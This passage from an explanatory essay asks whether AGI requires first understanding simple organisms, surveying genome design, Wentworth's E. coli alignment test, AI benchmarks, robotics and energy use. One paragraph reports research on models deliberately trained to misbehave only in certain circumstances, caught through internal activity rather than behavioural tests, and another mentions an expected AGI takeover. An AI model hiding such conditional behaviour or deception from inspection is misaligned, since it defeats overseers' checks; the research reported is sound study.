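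However, a 2025 result suggests that building something doesn't always require understanding it. Researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford used a model trained on genomes to write complete genomes for viruses that infect *E. coli*. They tested about 300, and 16 produced working viruses, some of which spread faster than the natural virus the researchers had started from. Nobody had to explain why the sequences work. But these genomes have only about 5,400 letters, a hundredth as many as the minimal cell's, and a virus relies on a living cell for most of what it needs to reproduce. The researchers also guided the model with a natural example, so this was partly copying too.

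Benson-Tilsen points out two weaknesses in the comparison. People understand genomes somewhat better than minds, and it is less clear what would count as synthetic life than what would count as AGI. Critics can add a more serious difference. In training, a language model is corrected after every word, and a slightly better guess gets a slightly better score. A designed genome usually either produces a living cell or doesn't, and each test takes days in a laboratory. Training works well when it can reward small improvements, so it might find the ideas in a mind much sooner than those in a bacterium. Benson-Tilsen answers that evolution provided the signal that shaped human minds, that this signal is subtle and takes a lot of resources to reproduce, and that poor substitutes bring small gains but miss the deeper ones.

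The two sides also mean different things by AGI. Benson-Tilsen means a system that could take control of the future of everything within its reach. Matching people across most cognitive tasks is a lower bar, and it wouldn't matter if a system had learned to do so by copying, since people learn most of their abilities from other people. Copying becomes a problem only if some of the tasks, such as original research, need ideas that aren't in the training data. The comparison is therefore a good reason to doubt confident predictions that AGI is close, but it isn't evidence that AGI is far off, and Benson-Tilsen doesn't use it that way. He says nobody knows when AGI will come, and he wants people to stop trying to build it because he expects it to kill everyone.

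### What a bacterium wants

Understanding simple organisms might help make AGI safe, even if nobody needs that knowledge to build it. John Wentworth suggests a way to find out in *The E-Coli Test for AI Alignment*. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want. He asks anyone with a method for this to put some *E. coli* under a microscope, act as the powerful AI, and use the method to give those particular cells what they want.

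Wentworth considers three easy answers to the question of what bacteria want, and rejects them all. The first is that the cells want to reproduce as much as possible. He replies that evolution favoured reproduction in people too, yet they don't want an AI to maximise their number of children. The second is that the cells only follow simple rules and have no consistent values, but human values aren't consistent either. The third is that bacteria are too simple to reflect on what they want, to which Wentworth replies that people may look similarly simple to a sufficiently powerful AI.

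One reader objected that a person, unlike an *E. coli* bacterium, can look at slightly wiser versions of themselves and say which best represents their values, and that version can then do the same. Wentworth granted this, but answered that if researchers lack the tools to think about the values of one cell, they probably can't tell whether the process would lead people anywhere good. Another reader pointed out that people will design the AI and can answer its questions. The reply was that communication is itself a hard problem, and that a cell could "answer" too, by swimming up one of two channels.

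A third reader took the test literally and proposed a several-year research programme to isolate every protein in the cell, chart each one's effects, and look for conditions that many proteins help produce but that have few further effects. Those conditions would be the best candidates for the cell's ultimate goals.

The bacterium's search for food is a good place to try this because biologists understand it well. *E. coli* swims towards aspartate, which it can use as food. It also swims towards a slightly altered form that it can't digest, because both molecules bind to the same receptor. We could say that the cell wants food and makes a mistake, that it wants whatever binds to the receptor, or that it wants nothing and simply tumbles less often when the receptor is occupied. Even knowing the mechanism in detail, we still can't tell which description is right. So a fuller account of *E.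 coli* might not be enough to pass the test. Researchers would also need a theory of what it means for a physical system to want something.

Several readers thought the third description was correct and that bacteria are the wrong test. One suggested mice, which more plausibly have preferences. This is a strong objection, because a method that works for people may need something that only creatures with minds can provide. But bacteria still have some value for testing general theories. A theory meant to find any system's goals from its mechanism should give a sensible answer for a bacterium, even if the answer is that it has none.

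Looking inside AI systems themselves has helped safety researchers more directly. Barez and colleagues describe models that researchers had deliberately trained to behave badly only in certain circumstances. Standard tests of behaviour missed this, but other researchers could detect it from the models' internal activity. Barez and colleagues also warn that if a team examines 30% of what a model computes and finds no sign of deception, there may still be deception in the other 70%. Even a complete account of how a model refuses dangerous requests wouldn't determine which requests it should refuse.

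In the discussion under his earlier essay, Byrnes says that engineers don't need to understand human social instincts to build AGI, but that understanding them would be very helpful for building an AGI that shares human concerns. He thinks those instincts are largely in the older parts of the brain that don't learn from scratch, and he expects them to be harder to understand than the cortex.

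## What AI systems can do without this understanding, and where animals still lead

AI developers have built their systems without waiting for biologists to finish explaining the worm. These systems are an imperfect test of the prerequisite claim, because only AGI could refute it outright. But in 2026, AI systems solved research-level mathematics problems, while robots still couldn't match a squirrel's agility in a tree. That is closer to the opposite of what we should expect if engineers had to work up from the simplest creatures, because machines built without that groundwork would then fail first at the most advanced thinking.

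### Hard mathematics and unfamiliar games

Tier 4, the hardest level of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark, consists of math problems that could take a specialist weeks, each with a definite answer that a computer can check. When it launched in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best model solved about 5%. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 97.6%, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story*, which doesn't give the test conditions. By then Epoch AI had corrected many faulty problems and reduced the set to 43, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable, but faulty problems can explain only part of the rise. A model can also sometimes reach a right answer without the proof a mathematician would need.

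A model might have met similar mathematics in its training text, but that is harder to argue for ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. Players must experiment to learn what each action does and what counts as winning. People can solve all the games. When the ARC Prize foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI model scored about 0.5%. By September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game.

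The lower score is the one to compare with those of other companies' models. It comes from ARC Prize's standard harness, in which a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The other harness also preserves the model's internal reasoning from one move to the next and compresses the record when it gets long. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported the effect of similar changes on an earlier model. How well a model learns a game evidently depends heavily on what it can remember. Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, presumably with the harness that preserves its reasoning.

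### Tasks that take people a week

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures them by the length of the tasks they can complete. It times skilled people on each task and fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. In simplified form, the chance of success is

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is how long the task takes a person and k sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half, so METR calls h the 50% time horizon. If h is 40 hours and k is 1, the model succeeds half the time on 40-hour tasks, but it reaches 80% only on tasks of 10 hours or less.

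*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure, reported a horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR published new measurements in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). Citing a report by The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models including Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months. That rate is consistent with the earlier figure for o3. Going from 110 minutes to 40 hours takes about 4.4 doublings, and Astra came out a little under 17 months after o3, so the horizon doubled about every 3.7 months.

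A model with a one-week horizon can't necessarily replace an employee for a week. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or computer security, and that a program can score them. The people METR timed were new to each project, so someone familiar with it would often be faster. Models' success also varies among tasks of similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

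The November update included tasks that depend on judgement, and the models did worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### How much AI research AI does

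OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents, programs that work through a task on their own, completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

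Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over to AI agents. The researchers who did the main training of GPT-6 Astra credited all its central ideas to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November, some researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding assistant.

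METR also examined internal data at Anthropic from August to October. As Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports, it concluded that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. On those central figures, progress without that help would have been

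1 + 0.2 × (2 − 1) = 1.2

times the earlier rate. Outsiders can't check this. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators say Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative.

The writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites two economists who think that rising spending and other inputs explain much of Anthropic's acceleration, though METR was confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause. Naam also found that agents' success rate on real research tasks drops below 80% once the tasks are longer than about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's data in the agents' favour. Projections from benchmarks had suggested tasks more than 30 times longer. Naam's figures are consistent with OpenAI's, since an agent can complete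 nearly half of its longer jobs and still be dependable only on very short ones, but the difference matters a lot to an employer. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on actual work from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees.

### What the results count against

Developers built all of these systems without a theory of how a worm or an ant works, because they trained the systems and didn't have to design their internal workings. The results are strong evidence against the view that advanced reasoning in AI requires biologists to explain simple organisms first. A defender of the prerequisite claim can still argue that the abilities AI lacks depend on that understanding.

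The results don't show that AGI exists. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company NVIDIA, announced after Astra's release that "AGI has arrived", but Entrepreneur points out that OpenAI didn't claim this. The best results all come from tasks whose answers a computer can check, because developers improve models by rewarding success. This is difficult when success is vague or takes months to confirm, as in choosing a research direction, and most jobs include a lot of work like that. A model could therefore keep improving on benchmarks for some time without matching people across most cognitive tasks.

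### Moravec's paradox and Brooks's insects

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec observed that it was easier to get a computer to play checkers like an adult than to see and move like a one-year-old. He explained this difference, now known as Moravec's paradox, by evolution. Animals have been perceiving and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made them so good at it that we don't notice how difficult it is. Abstract reasoning is recent, and we find it hard partly because our brains have had little time to adapt to it.

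In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), Rodney Brooks used the same history to argue that engineers should start with insect-level behaviour. He noted that single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, insects about 450 million years ago and humans about 2.5 million years ago. So 87% of the time since the first cells appeared had passed before there were any insects. Brooks concluded that language and reasoning must be fairly simple once a creature can move around and stay alive. His six-legged robot, Genghis, had no map or central plan. It ran 57 small programs, many of which controlled a single leg, and together they let it walk over rough ground.

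This is advice about what to build first, and recent AI work supports part of it. Language and reasoning did turn out to be manageable, but engineers built systems that handle them without first building an artificial insect.

Moravec's and Brooks's timescales are also a poor measure of difficulty, because natural selection was not directed toward mathematics, which would have been no use to an early fish. A simpler explanation for much of the paradox today is a difference in data, since people have written down an enormous amount of reasoning but hardly anyone has recorded how hard their fingers press on an egg. Critics can add that the paradox depends on well-chosen examples, which leave out the tasks that are easy for both people and computers and those that neither can do, such as forecasting the weather a year ahead.

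### Squirrels, beavers and robots

In 2023 Anthony Zador and more than twenty other neuroscientists and AI researchers proposed an "embodied Turing test" in *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*. To pass, an artificial animal has to cope with the world as well as the real animal does, whereas Turing's original test requires a machine to pass for a person in a written conversation. An artificial beaver might have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel might have to jump through trees. Zador and his colleagues wanted researchers to start with simple animals and work up to more complex ones, because they think human intelligence rests on abilities people share with other animals.

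A squirrel's skill at leaping between branches would be hard for a robot to match. In 2021 Hunt and colleagues had wild fox squirrels leap from artificial branches that bent by different amounts. The squirrels adjusted to an unfamiliar branch within about five jumps, and none of them fell. In 2025 engineers in Berkeley got a one-legged robot to leap and land on a narrow pipe, which is a small part of the same skill.

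Robots are improving quickly, so any claim about what they can't do should be dated. In 2022 a Swiss team described a four-legged robot, ANYmal, that hiked a 2.2-kilometre mountain trail without falling, in about the time a hiking guide recommends for people. The winning robot in Beijing's first half-marathon for humanoids, in April 2025, took 2 hours 40 minutes. A year later the winner took just over 50 minutes, faster than any person has run the distance. It ran on a prepared road, though, so its time is little evidence of how it would do in a forest. A paper in *Nature* in April 2026 reported that Sony's table tennis robot, Ace, won three of five matches against elite players but lost to two professionals.

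Household work is harder to judge. In January 2026 the company Figure released a video of its humanoid robot emptying and refilling a dishwasher for four minutes without human control. But companies choose which videos to release, and this one doesn't show how often the robot fails. A contest at the end of 2025 gives a better measure, because it tested programs that controlled a simulated robot on 50 household jobs. The winning program scored 26%, including credit for partly finished jobs. People had completed the same jobs by steering the simulated robot remotely, so its body can't have been the main limitation.

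Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, predicted in January 2026 that robots in real use would remain far less dexterous than people beyond 2036. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he pointed out that a human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors, whereas many companies were training robots on videos of people working, which don't record touch. He described an experiment in which a person lit a match in a few seconds, then took about four times as long with numbed fingertips. He also thinks large walking robots are unsafe to stand near. A robot scaled up to twice the height has eight times the mass, so it needs far more energy to keep its balance and can do much more damage if it falls.

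Brooks's argument about touch is strongest against companies that rely on video alone. Figure says the fingertips of its current robot can detect a weight of three grams, and it has shown the robot picking out single pills. Brooks can fairly answer that a few sensors per finger are far short of thousands, and that nobody yet has a large touch dataset to train on.

### Learning quickly and for a lifetime

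Animals can learn a lot from very little. Rosenberg and colleagues (2021) let thirsty mice explore a dark maze in which six forks in a row led to 64 dead ends, one of which had water. The mice learned the direct route after finding the water only about ten times. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13, while Meta trained its Llama 3 language models on about 15 trillion word fragments, or very roughly 11 trillion words. That is

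1.1 × 10¹³ / 10⁸ = 110,000

times as many.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the model, which learned many languages and a good part of science from its text, and started from random numbers rather than a brain shaped by evolution. A trained model can also learn some new things quickly, as Astra did with the puzzle games. It does this by using the record of its current task, without changing its weights, so it loses what it learned when the task ends unless the software has saved notes.

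Changing the weights would make the learning permanent, but it can damage what the model already knows. The small network from the previous section had learned that apples cost 2 and pears cost 3. If we now train it only on receipts from another shop, where apples cost 4 and pears cost 1, its weights will move to 4 and 1, and it will get the first shop's receipts wrong unless the errors happen to cancel. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. A larger network has room for both sets of prices, but developers usually have to keep mixing old examples with the new ones. Animals manage without such a procedure. A bird called Clark's nutcracker hides seeds in thousands of places each autumn and still finds many of them more than six months later, while continuing to learn other things.

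### Energy

In its first 20 years, a human brain running on 20 watts uses

20 W × 175,000 hours = 3.5 megawatt-hours

Training Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If each chip did 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and drew 1,400 watts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, the training used about 390,000 megawatt-hours, roughly 110,000 times as much energy as the brain.

For a single question, though, the model may use less energy than a person's brain. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a typical ChatGPT query took about 0.3 watt-hours, which a brain uses in 54 seconds, so a person who needed an hour to answer the same question would use more. An agent that works for hours uses far more energy than a single query. Developers can also copy a trained model and spread the energy used in training over millions of users.

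### LeCun's objection

Yann LeCun, who helped develop convolutional networks and was one of the researchers behind the embodied Turing test, still thinks language models won't lead to human-level intelligence. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company, AMI Labs, that works on an alternative. He often compares a language model with a four-year-old, who has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes send the brain about 2 megabytes a second, the child has received

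16,000 × 3,600 × 2 × 10⁶ ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes

which is about as much as the text used to train the largest language models. Reading that text would take a person hundreds of thousands of years. LeCun concludes that text alone contains too little about how the physical world works.

A fair objection is that most of what reaches the eyes is repetitive, and that people who are blind from birth reason as well as anyone else. LeCun accepts that video is repetitive but thinks this helps, because a system can learn only from patterns that recur. He wants AI to learn a "world model" that predicts what an action will lead to. Predicting every pixel would waste effort on things like the movement of leaves, so his systems predict a summary instead. If E turns a scene into a summary, x is the scene now, a is an action and y is the scene afterwards, training reduces

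‖F(E(x), a) − E(y)‖²

where F is the prediction. (The training also has to stop E from giving every scene the same summary, which would make the error zero.) In 2025 his group at Meta trained such a model on more than a million hours of video and 62 hours of robot data. It could then plan how a robot arm should pick up and move unfamiliar objects in a laboratory it hadn't seen, and succeeded 65% to 80% of the time.

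LeCun's 2023 argument that a language model must go wrong in long answers because its errors accumulate has held up less well. If each word has a 1% chance of ruining the answer, the chance that all 1,000 words are correct is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. The calculation assumes that a model can't recover from a mistake. Some models now finish week-long programming tasks, writing far more than 1,000 words, because they test and correct their work.

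Many people at AI companies think present methods will be enough for most office work. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas said that existing algorithms could automate white-collar jobs even if nobody improved them, given enough of the right data. Infobae reports that METR, which has less of a stake in the answer, saw no sign of a major obstacle to progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months, though it wasn't confident about this. Douglas's condition is hard to meet for tasks that take months or depend on touch, because nobody has much data on them. But he and LeCun could both be right if language models learn to do most office work and never learn physical tasks such as clearing a table.

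### What AGI has to include

Whether such a system would count as AGI depends on the definition. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, which seems to include carpentry. The forecasting site Metaculus has questions about two versions of AGI, and the more demanding one requires a robot that can assemble a complicated model car from instructions. In October 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a purely cognitive definition with ten equally weighted areas, such as mathematics, memory and reasoning. They gave GPT-5 an overall score of 57%, but zero for storing new long-term memories.

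| Where AI falls short | If AGI means cognitive work | If AGI includes physical skill |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement in open-ended work | matters | matters |
| Lasting learning | matters | matters |
| Learning from little data | matters where data are scarce | matters more, since data on touch and movement are scarce |
| Dexterity and movement | doesn't matter | matters |
| Energy use | raises the cost | also limits how long a robot can work |

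Under the cognitive definition of AGI, a sceptic in late 2026 has to rely mainly on AI's gaps in judgement and lasting learning. These gaps are real, but we can infer little from the worm's unexplained neurons about how hard they will be to close. If AGI must also have physical skill, the sceptic has a stronger case that it is some way off, and Brooks's doubts about hands are directly relevant.

Even then, engineers may not need to understand simple animals first. ANYmal's engineers trained its walking program in simulation, by trial and error, and didn't need to know how a goat's nervous system controls its legs. Brooks himself thinks dexterous robots need better touch sensors and data on touch. Engineers might get useful ideas for both from the biology of skin, but more from human hands than from bacteria or worms.
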